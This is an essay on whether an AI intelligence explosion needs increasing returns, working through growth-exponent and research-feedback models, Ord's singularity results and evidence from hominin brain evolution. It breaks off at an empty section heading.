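# Whether an intelligence takeoff needs increasing returns, and what the evolution of brains suggests for AI

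## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

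The argument makes the first step plausible but doesn't establish how large the later steps will be. That depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to get. Suppose a machine produces a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor manages an improvement of 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but ability levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. If every step adds 10 percent, ability compounds at a constant rate. If the percentages increase, the growth rate keeps rising.

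Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as the central open problem. The paper quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems the improved mind can design. Nobody has established the thesis in general, and much of the debate is about what could count as evidence for it.

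Good was already drawing on evolution three years before the better-known paper. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. Good inferred that the main difficulty might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. The essay also allows that machines might reach a ceiling, though Good thought the odds were against it.

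Good used the time evolution took to make a step as a guide to how hard that step would be for an engineer. People still disagree about whether this inference is legitimate, and their arguments are hard to follow without knowing a few terms.

### Returns

The return on an investment is the output it produces for a given input. The marginal return is the gain from one more unit of input. Returns diminish if the marginal return falls as input grows, are constant if it stays level, and increase if it rises. In every column of the table, the first unit of input adds 8 points on some scale of ability, and the columns differ only in how much the later units add. Running totals are in brackets.

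| Unit of input | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 (8) | 8 (8) | 8 (8) |
| Second | 4 (12) | 8 (16) | 16 (24) |
| Third | 2 (14) | 8 (24) | 32 (56) |
| Fourth | 1 (15) | 8 (32) | 64 (120) |

Under diminishing returns, each added unit of input yields less than the one before, but the total still rises. How much it rises per year also depends on how quickly units are added, so progress need not be slow. A field that doubles its research budget every year may advance at a steady pace even though each extra dollar buys less than the last.

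Ability also has no natural unit, so whether returns diminish can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a mind with zero points of ability can solve one problem of some kind, and each extra point doubles the number it can solve. If successive units of input raise its total to 8, 12, 14 and 15 points, it can solve 256, 4,096, 16,384 and 32,768 problems. Each unit of input adds fewer points than the one before, but a larger number of problems the mind can solve. A claim that intelligence has diminishing returns therefore means little until its author names both the input and the scale.

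### Fitness, capability and reinvestment

"Returns to intelligence" can refer to at least three quantities, and arguments about takeoff often slide from one to another.

Fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success, and natural selection favors a trait only if it raises fitness. Biologists use expected rather than actual offspring because the actual number depends partly on luck. For example, lightning may kill the better adapted of two animals before it breeds. Philosophers still argue over the exact definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the success of Darwin's theory depends on it. A fitness return is the gain in fitness from a larger brain or from better cognition.

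A capability return is the gain in problem-solving ability from a given amount of input. The input may be brain tissue, computer hardware, research or natural selection, and there is no reason to expect the same return from each. Tripling a brain's size without changing its organisation is also a different input from reorganising a brain of fixed size, and human evolution probably involved some enlargement and some reorganisation.

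A reinvestment return is the further improvement a mind can produce by using its latest gain in ability to improve itself or its successor. Good's argument depends on this kind of return.

Ability, fitness return and reinvestment return can easily differ. Suppose an animal is slightly cleverer than the rest of its group. In a drought, it may find water that its neighbours cannot, and so leave many more offspring than they do. In a run of good years, when water is easy to find, its larger brain may only make it need more food, and it may leave no offspring at all. Its ability is the same in both cases, and only modestly above average, but the fitness return is large in the drought and negative in the good years. The reinvestment return is zero throughout, because the animal cannot use its cleverness to design a better brain for its young.

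Yudkowsky makes part of this separation explicit by distinguishing the cognitive return on brain size, or how much a larger brain improves thinking, from the fitness return on cognition, or how much better thinking increases the number of offspring. The second can be low even when the first is high. John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had one child, and an animal that already outwits the deer it hunts gains little by outwitting them more thoroughly. So if brains stopped growing, that would not show that larger brains had stopped producing better thinking. In an endnote, Good had similarly noted that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making a person top-heavy, which would be a physical limit on head size rather than a limit on the cognitive benefits of a larger brain.

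Human evolution provides less direct evidence about reinvestment returns than about fitness or capability returns. Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line) could not use gains in intelligence to redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky points out that people benefited from agriculture, science and computing but could not use those benefits to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An argument from hominin history to the future of AI therefore has to justify inferring reinvestment returns from fitness or capability returns.

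### Fast and discontinuous takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. A takeoff is discontinuous if capability jumps above its earlier trend, as it might if a single insight turned a weak system into a very strong one within days. It is fast but continuous if growth steepens gradually, so that each new system is only somewhat better than the last, even though new systems arrive more and more quickly. An intelligence explosion could take either form, and a jump could also happen without self-improvement.

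In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the four years could overlap that year, any growing economy that doubled in one year would pass, since it would also have doubled over the four years ending with that one.

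"Slow" is a misleading word for a takeoff in which the economy doubles in four years. That takes growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy now grows at roughly 3 percent and needs more than twenty years to double. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that a slow takeoff is also in a sense the faster of the two. If both paths reach the same level of AI on the same date, AI is more capable at every earlier moment on the gradual path, because weaker systems have already been raising capability. Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff the post describes, avoids the word and instead estimates the time between AI that could automate 20 percent of jobs and AI that could automate all of them.

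Davidson's measure concerns what AI could do, while Christiano's concerns what the economy has produced. Output may lag capability by years if companies are slow to adopt the technology, so a sharp jump in capability might appear as a gradual rise in output. This is a weakness in Christiano's test as a measure of AI progress, but the test gives two sides who had been using "fast" and "slow" in different senses something definite to disagree about.

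### The human record

Much of the argument over jumps is about how humans compare with chimpanzees, and readers need only a few dates and brain volumes to follow it.

The date when the human and chimpanzee lines split is unsettled. In *Parting ways*, d’Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026) pooled estimates based on whole genomes and arrived at 8.0 million years ago, with a range of about 7.3 to 8.7 million. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) gives 5.5 to 6.3 million. The fossils favour the older date if *Sahelanthropus*, which lived in Chad about 7 million years ago, belongs to either line, because the split must then have come before it. Whether it does is controversial. The disagreement matters little for judging returns, since almost all the growth in hominin brain size came millions of years after either date.

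Brains do not fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skull as a close substitute. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the following averages. The last column divides each by the paper's figure of 405 ml for living chimpanzees.

| Species | Approximate date | Mean volume (ml) | Multiple of chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 0.9 |
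| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 1.1 |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *Homo erectus*, on many classifications) | 2.0–1.5 million years ago | 825 | 2.0 |
| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 1.3 million–110,000 years ago | 959 | 2.4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 3.0 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Pleistocene | before about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 3.7 |
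| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 | 3.3 |

Some of these averages come from very few skulls, with one for *Sahelanthropus* and four each for *A. afarensis* and *H. ergaster*. Individuals also vary a good deal. The fifteen *H. erectus* skulls range from 780 to 1,225 ml, which includes the *H. ergaster* average and almost reaches the *H. heidelbergensis* average. *H. sapiens* is at least 230,000 years old, so the late Pleistocene row describes our species well after its origin.

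Brain size roughly tripled over the four million years or so between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, according to *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025). Bodies grew too, but not nearly enough to account for the increase. On the paper's figures, the brain went from about twice the size expected for the body to more than five times. The growth was uneven. *A. afarensis* lived several million years after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, but its brain was only about a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) places the start of sustained growth at about 2.0 million years ago. More recently the trend has reversed, and people today have brains about 11 percent smaller than those of late Pleistocene *H. sapiens*.

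Yudkowsky says the human brain is "around four times" the size of a chimpanzee's and cites no source. The measured ratio is 3.3 for people alive today, or 3.7 for their larger-brained predecessors. Tattersall and colleagues do report a fourfold increase, but from the earliest hominins, at about 350 ml, to *H. sapiens* at its peak of 1,499 ml. Those hominins had smaller brains than living chimpanzees, so the fourfold figure is not the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size. The lower ratio slightly strengthens Yudkowsky's point that human intelligence did not require anything like a hundredfold increase in brain tissue.

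People disagree about what the evolution of brains implies for AI. Yudkowsky holds that natural selection kept producing substantial cognitive gains without taking longer and longer over each one, so an AI that can reinvest its own gains should improve explosively. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that later made humans so powerful, whereas developers will select AI systems for usefulness all along, so he expects no comparable jump. Another view is that most of the human advantage comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge that groups pass on and add to over generations, and that bigger brains or better algorithms may not bring a gain of that size again. Sceptics of any explosion expect each improvement in intelligence to take so much more effort than the last that self-improvement soon slows to a halt.

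## Does a takeoff need increasing returns?

Self-improvement can speed up even if sceptics of an intelligence explosion are right that each improvement will take more effort than the last. It does so if each improvement adds more to the supply of effort than to the difficulty of the next step. The returns a takeoff needs also depend on how extreme it is, and the mildest kind needs no feedback.

### Proportionality and the multiplication factor

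Chalmers's proportionality thesis is the simplest statement of the requirement. Taken literally, it means that a machine 10 points more intelligent than its designer builds a successor 10 points more intelligent than itself, and so on, so ability rises by the same amount each generation. If each gain is 10 percent instead, ability compounds to about 2.6 times its starting level after ten generations and almost 14,000 times after a hundred. Neither reading specifies how long a generation takes, so the thesis alone doesn't determine how fast ability rises in a year.

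Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a nuclear pile. When a uranium atom splits, it emits neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first pile to sustain a reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Its k was 1.0006, and neutron levels doubled every two minutes.

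Growth was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons are delayed, coming from the later breakdown of fission products. The "prompt" neutrons, released immediately, had a multiplication factor of only 0.9946, so the reaction couldn't grow without the delayed ones. If prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. In both cases a doubling takes about 1,160 rounds of fission, since 1.0006 multiplied by itself that many times is about 2. But a round lasts a tenth of a second on average if growth depends on delayed neutrons, and less than a ten-thousandth of a second if it doesn't. Two piles with the same return per round can therefore differ more than a thousandfold in speed.

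In one of Yudkowsky's three scenarios for AI, the fizzle, k is below 1. One argument for expecting this is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each step of progress, so w units of thinking bring a gain of only log(w). With 1,000 units and base-10 logarithms, the first gain is 3. Reinvesting it makes 1,003 units, which bring a gain of 3.001, and progress has almost stopped. This assumes that the gain is measured in the same units as the work. If the machine had instead become three times as fast, it would have had 3,000 units to use in the next round.

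In a combustion, k is slightly above 1. This also seems to be true of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially while clever people reinvested their discoveries in it. As AI takes over more of the work, the growth rate rises gradually, perhaps until the economy takes between a month and a year to double. In an explosion, prompt k is far above 1, because an AI can rewrite its software or get more hardware without waiting for new chip factories.

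The factor k shows whether a quantity grows or declines, but not whether its growth accelerates. Any fixed k above 1 gives exponential growth. At k = 2, for example, the quantity doubles every round. Growth accelerates only if the return changes as ability rises or the rounds get shorter.

### The growth exponent

The usual way to let the return change is to make the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

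rate of improvement = c × A^p

Here A is ability, c is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 1, a system twice as able adds ability twice as fast, so its percentage growth rate stays the same. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises, and if p is above 1, it increases. The exponent therefore measures the return on reinvesting ability, and its value depends on the scale used to measure A.

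The table shows ability over five years, starting from A = 1 and with c equal to 1 per year.

| After | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 years | 6.3 | 13.8 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 years | 9.0 | 28.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 12.3 | 57.7 | 148 | infinite |

For any p other than 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − p) × t)^(1/(1 − p)), where t is the number of years. At p = 1.2, this becomes A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5. After four years the bracket is 0.2 and A is 3,125. The bracket reaches zero at five years, so A grows without limit as t approaches five.

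At p = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 0.65 years and each later one takes about 87 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into five years, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds 1. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a model is called singular. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use these equations expect them to fit for a while and then fail, as an exponential equation for population growth fails when food runs short.

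The threshold at p = 1 matters less in practice than in theory. At p = 1.01, A becomes infinite only after 100 years, and after four years it is 59, compared with 55 at p = 1. The columns would also be hard to tell apart after one year, when A is 2.6 at p = 0.9 and 3.1 at p = 1.2, a gap that a rough measure of ability could easily miss.

### Harder ideas, faster research

Where would a growth exponent above 1 come from if ideas keep getting harder to find? Several recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Leaving out a constant, it reads:

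rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and L is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 52 percent more, because they duplicate each other's work and are hard to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the workforce is fixed, each doubling of A cuts its annual growth rate by about 24 percent.

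With a fixed human workforce, the growth exponent is 1 − β. That is always below 1, so growth can't even stay exponential unless somebody keeps hiring. Full automation changes this, because more efficient software runs more AI researchers on the same computers. Labour becomes computing power times A. With computing power constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^λ × A^(1 − β), and so

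p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore faster than exponential whenever λ exceeds β. When λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 makes p 1.2, which gives the last column of the table, and a β of 0.7 makes p 0.9.

Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies research output by 1.52. It also makes further ideas harder to find, which multiplies the percentage growth per unit of research by 0.76 if β is 0.4. The product is 1.15, so research speeds up. If β is 0.7, the second factor is 0.62 and the product is 0.93, so research slows down. In both cases, each further percentage point of efficiency takes more research than the last. Diminishing returns to research, which are a capability return, are therefore compatible with reinvestment either speeding research up or letting it slow down.

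Much of the literature expresses this condition as a returns ratio, λ divided by β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress fades over time when the ratio is below 1. At 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as the ratio stays there. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the growth exponent, p, as 1 plus β times the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. The exponent and the ratio therefore cross 1 together but differ everywhere else, and published estimates of the ratio are uncertain enough to fall on both sides of 1.

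The formula assumes that software efficiency turns directly into research labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add an intermediate step, in which more efficient software makes AI more capable, which then speeds up research. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 percent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add up the loops to get the growth exponent. With β at 0.4, the effect of existing software on its own improvement contributes 0.6. If 1 percent more efficiency brings 1 percent more capability, and that brings 0.6 percent more research, the AI loop contributes another 0.6 and the total is 1.2. But if 1 percent more efficiency brings only half a percent more capability, the AI loop contributes 0.3 and the total is 0.9, which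 is too low for growth to accelerate.

Any of these elasticities could change over time. If AI can do most research tasks but lacks judgement, the remaining human researchers may be a bottleneck, and so could a shortage of data or of computers for experiments. Growth may then accelerate for a while before slowing, which Cunningham and colleagues think is likely.

Other feedback loops can also add to the one in software. AI might improve chips, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. So growth could still explode if the software loop is too weak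 on its own, though the loops that run through factories and investment are slower.

Developers can also lower the exponent p by moving AI researchers to other work, such as safety, but the share moved has to rise with capability. Li and colleagues show that moving a fixed share only postpones a singularity, because it reduces c but not p. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, slowing growth to exponential would require nine-tenths of the researchers to be doing other work by the time efficiency had grown a thousandfold.

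### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In these models, any growth that is faster than exponential also reaches infinity in a finite time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this is a side effect of raising A to a power. He replaces A^p with an arbitrary function of A and finds that growth outruns every exponential under different conditions from those under which it reaches infinity.

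Ord's main example is a rate of improvement equal to A × log(A). Percentage growth is then log(A), which rises without limit, so ability eventually overtakes any exponential. Starting from A = 2 and using natural logarithms, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. For large n, the nth doubling takes about 1/n years. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into a finite time. Ability therefore remains finite at every date, even though it squares every 0.69 years.

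In general, if ability A grows at a rate f(A), each small gain takes a time proportional to 1/f(A). The sum of these times, from the starting level to infinity, is the time ability takes to become infinite. If that sum is finite, growth is singular. The sum is finite for f(A) = A^1.2 and for A × log(A)², but infinite for A × log(A).

AI research could follow A × log(A) if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003, partly because it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the form holds only in a very narrow range of cases. If ideas get very slightly harder to find, so that the rate is multiplied by A^(−0.01), growth eventually drops below exponential. Ord accepts this and would treat the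 case as an interesting footnote if feedback were instantaneous.

### How long each round takes

Someone or something has to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help with the next one. The time each round takes is the generation time, and Ord's more important results come from including it in the model.

Suppose that every round takes a year and adds A² to ability, where A is the current ability. Starting from 1, ability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then past 3 million, with the number of digits roughly doubling each time. If ability instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per year, it would reach infinity at the end of the first year, when the version with rounds has only reached 2. No other rule for the gain per round would produce a singularity, because only finitely many year-long rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds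 get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as a week or a second.

Li and colleagues reach the same result for the standard research model. In their version, new software takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the latest software. Any such delay, however short, removes the singularity. With an illustrative delay of three months and an illustrative returns ratio of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof covers only models in which all feedback passes through the delay, so a second channel that acted immediately would need its own analysis.

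What if the rounds keep getting shorter without limit? Ord's Singularity Theorem gives an exact answer for improvement in rounds. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period; and
- ability grows without limit over those rounds.

The first condition holds if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the nth round takes 1/n years, for the same reason that growth at a rate of A × log(A) doesn't reach infinity in finite time. A singularity needs both conditions. If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, adding one point per round is enough, so even the straight-line reading of Chalmers's thesis would do. But even enormous gains per round won't produce a singularity if the rounds don't shrink fast enough.

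Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, had used shrinking rounds in a 1985 model, which Ord recounts. Suppose computer speeds double every two years and AI takes over the research behind this. After one doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on, for a total of four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total can be finite even if speeds don't grow exponentially from one machine generation to the next. It is finite if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Both models leave out the growing difficulty of making better chips and the time needed to manufacture them.

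Ord's first example has no singularity because its rounds have a fixed length. Progress in separate steps can still produce one if the steps come faster and faster. Li and colleagues also study a version in which improvements arrive one at a time, at random moments, and more often as capability rises. The waits between improvements then shrink towards zero, and growth is singular exactly when the returns ratio is above 1, as in the smooth model.

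One of Ord's own comparisons shows why the theorem is a poor guide to how dramatic a takeoff would be. In process one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, yet the process is never singular. Process two is singular, although its nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. If both start at A = 1, process one finishes four rounds in a little over two years, by which time A has 620 digits. Process two takes about 100 years to reach its singularity, and ten years before that date A is still only about 230.

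How much AI improves in a given period depends on how short each round of improvement can get. Chan and colleagues say that training runs for the largest AI models can take three months or more, but that developers might get round this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one. How far this can go is unclear. Ord points out that feedback loops in AI range from decades, for new chipmaking technology, to seconds, for rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The short loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

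Suppose each round doubles ability, and rounds shorten from a year to six months to three months, then can't get any shorter. Growth rises from twofold a year to sixteenfold a year and stays there. If rounds could shrink to a week, growth would reach about 4.5 million billion-fold a year, though some other limit would intervene first. This acceleration doesn't need increasing returns per round, because each round still only doubles ability. Ord thinks a path of this shape is plausible: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration while rounds get shorter, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

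### The choice of scale

All of this depends on what A measures. In chess, a gap of 400 points in Elo rating means that the stronger player's odds of winning are ten to one. A chess program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.78 every year, which is exponential growth. The growth exponent is therefore 0 if A is the Elo rating and 1 if A is the odds, although the program and its games are the same. If A is the odds and grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), the odds would grow faster than exponentially, while the Elo rating would grow only exponentially.

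Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of scale. If odds go to infinity by some date, so does their logarithm, and therefore so does the Elo rating. Ord shows that a singularity on one scale is always a singularity on another if each scale grows without limit whenever the other does.

Some pairs of scales fail that condition. For example, as the average number of tasks that a system completes between mistakes goes to infinity, the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100 percent. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, uses to track progress. The time horizon is how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail at it too often. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind in the test, but a system could achieve that and still learn more slowly than a person or lack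 originality.

In the standard research model, A is efficiency, which has a natural unit: the amount of AI labour a given computer can supply. The growth exponent therefore has a definite meaning. But the model then describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, and doesn't describe how much more intelligent the AI becomes. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on raising intelligence when that would help more. However, unlimited labour may not be enough in fields where no program can check whether an answer is good, because much recent progress has relied on such checks.

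Measurement also cannot establish whether growth is singular, because that depends on returns at every level of ability up to infinity, and nobody can observe those. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent looks like the start of a singularity, but if the pattern continued, ability would stay finite forever. An exponent above 1 over some range is therefore only weak evidence of a coming singularity.

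Even an observer who knew what form the acceleration would take might recognise it late. Li and colleagues imagine one who sees every new idea as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and has to tell whether progress is steady or accelerating in one particular way. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine ideas to keep the chance of error below 5 percent, and by then only 9 percent of the expected time to the singularity is left. If each idea raises capability by 1 percent, the observer needs 130 ideas, but 60 percent of the time remains.

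### Which takeoffs need which returns

| Kind of takeoff | What it needs |
|---|---|
| One large jump or lasting speed-up | A large gain from automating research, with no feedback |
| Exponential growth at a much higher rate | The same percentage gain each round, in short rounds |
| Growth faster than exponential for a time | A growth exponent above 1, or steady percentage gains in ever shorter rounds |
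| Singular growth | Instant feedback and returns that stay high enough at every level, or unlimited gains over rounds whose total length is finite |

The jump in the top row can be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of them, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as much labour speeds up research about 63 times. Suppose there is then no feedback, so the AI workforce never grows or improves again, and β is 0.7. When software efficiency has risen tenfold, percentage growth is still almost 13 times what it was under human researchers. These figures are probably too high, because experiments also need computers, whose supply would not grow a thousandfold. But even a tenfold speed-up would, as Ord notes, fit a decade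 of progress into each year, with many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

The strength of the feedback matters more the further ability has to rise. With c equal to 1 per year, a thousandfold increase takes 3.7 years at p = 1.2, 6.9 years at p = 1, about 10 years at p = 0.9 and 61 years at p = 0.5. An exponent slightly below 1 therefore delays a large gain by only a few years. A ceiling may also stop growth before a thousandfold increase. Ord lists several, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, any of which might take effect long before AI is as intelligent as physics allows.

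Christiano's test distinguishes slow takeoffs from fast ones in yet another way. It counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. If output followed the power law, the doubling just before the first one-year doubling would take 2^(p − 1) years. That is four years or less if p is at most 3, so singular growth at p = 1.2 would count as slow. An economy that had always grown at 3 percent a year and suddenly began to grow thirty times as fast would count as fast, even without increasing returns.

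## The case that human evolution shows no diminishing returns

Nobody has yet watched a mind redesign itself from the human level upward, so there is no direct record of how hard that is. The nearest substitute is the fossil record of hominins, whose brains natural selection improved over several million years. Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion draws heavily on it. The case took shape in 2008 in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives the fullest version. It runs as follows:

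1. Natural selection is a slow and blind way to design a brain.
2. It still went on improving hominin brains without needing vastly more time for each improvement.
3. So, at least up to the human level, better brains did not become sharply harder to design.
4. An AI that improves itself faces the same problem, but each success gives it more power to solve the rest. It should therefore climb faster and faster.

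The first three steps are about a capability return, and the fourth turns it into a reinvestment return.

### The pace of the climb

Selection acts on small variations in existing genes, and the variants whose bearers leave more offspring become common. It has no foresight, so it doesn't favor a change that would help only in combination with two others that haven't yet appeared. Yudkowsky also assumes that selection worked in roughly the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, since nothing in that period changed it as fundamentally as the origin of sexual reproduction had. Without that assumption, a steady pace might only mean that selection grew more powerful as improvements became harder to find.

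After the first neurons appeared, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Australopithecus*-level brains and only a few million more to produce human ones. Sharply diminishing returns might have produced *Australopithecus*-level brains within a few million years and human brains 800 million years later. If each major improvement had taken ten times as much selection as the one before, a step that took 2 million years would have been followed by one that took 20 million. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Homo habilis*, an earlier species with a smaller brain, took to become *H. erectus*.

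Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that the species are arbitrary markers. If 3.2 million years separate fossils A and B, and 1.8 million separate B and C, nobody can infer returns from the intervals without knowing how much ability each step added. His first reply, which he admits is not rigorous, is that throat anatomy, tools and campfires seem to have progressed at a linear or slightly faster pace. Brain size seems to him to have followed the same pattern.

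The brain volumes that Tattersall and colleagues report fit that description. The average rose by 379 ml from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo ergaster* and by 505 ml from *H. ergaster* to people today, each time over about 1.7 million years. But brain volume doesn't directly measure ability, and nobody has a scale for comparing the intelligence of the three species. The record makes a tenfold increase in difficulty per step hard to believe, though a twofold increase could easily go unnoticed.

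### Why the brain grew instead of shrinking

Yudkowsky's next piece of evidence is the brain's energy use, which can be considered without a scale for measuring ability. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscle or to fighting disease. If one more unit of energy added more fitness in the immune system than in the brain, mutations that moved energy from the brain to the immune system would spread. The immune system's marginal return would then fall and the brain's would rise until the two were about equal. A species near equilibrium should therefore get about the same fitness from the last unit of energy used by each organ.

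Now suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that it can do its old work on 19 percent of the body's energy. The animal can keep thinking as well as before and spend the spare 1 percent elsewhere, or it can keep the energy in the brain and think better. There are two reasons why the brain might shrink:

- **Better thinking may bring little extra fitness.** Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will respond to more efficient light bulbs by spending less on lighting.
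- **More neurons may bring little extra thinking.** Yudkowsky imagines meals that each need a bun, which takes one unit of work, and a hot dog. The first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. If buns became free, 54 units would still make only nine meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. In the same way, if one part of the brain scales badly, savings in another part may not buy any more thought.

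Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominin brains that larger brains brought significantly better thinking, and that better thinking brought significantly more offspring. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, total spending on it can rise because each dollar buys more light and people want much more of it.

The growth of the human brain is evidence against sharply diminishing returns, but it doesn't establish increasing returns. Better algorithms raised the fitness gained from giving an extra unit of energy to a brain of the old size. The brain then grew until that gain again matched the gain from giving the energy to other organs. Each extra neuron may still have added less than the one before, provided that better algorithms kept raising the return at every brain size. The growth also counts as evidence only if better wiring,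 rather than a richer diet or some other change, made larger brains worth the energy they used.

When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky warned against treating the growth as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size, because most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and humans was probably in the brain's algorithms. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain alone had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much faster.

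Larger brains and better algorithms may also have reinforced each other. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves every process by 1 percent is worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. Likewise, a better algorithm is worth more in a brain with more neurons to run it. Yudkowsky thinks this feedback loop may have driven hominin evolution, and that a large addition of computing power might start an intelligence explosion in an AI that had been improving only slowly. He sees no way to estimate how likely such an explosion is.

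The inference does not extend to recent times. The difficulty of childbirth limits the size of a baby's head, which could explain why brains stopped growing even if larger ones would have been far more intelligent. But some people with unusually large heads were born without killing their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky concludes that selection for brain size itself has not been strong in recent times. If brains have recently shrunk because their algorithms improved, people have not necessarily become less intelligent, but either the fitness return on thinking or the cognitive return on neurons must have levelled off. By that reasoning, the 11 percent decline in brain size since the late Pleistocene is some evidence of diminishing returns.

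### Why weak mutations rarely spread

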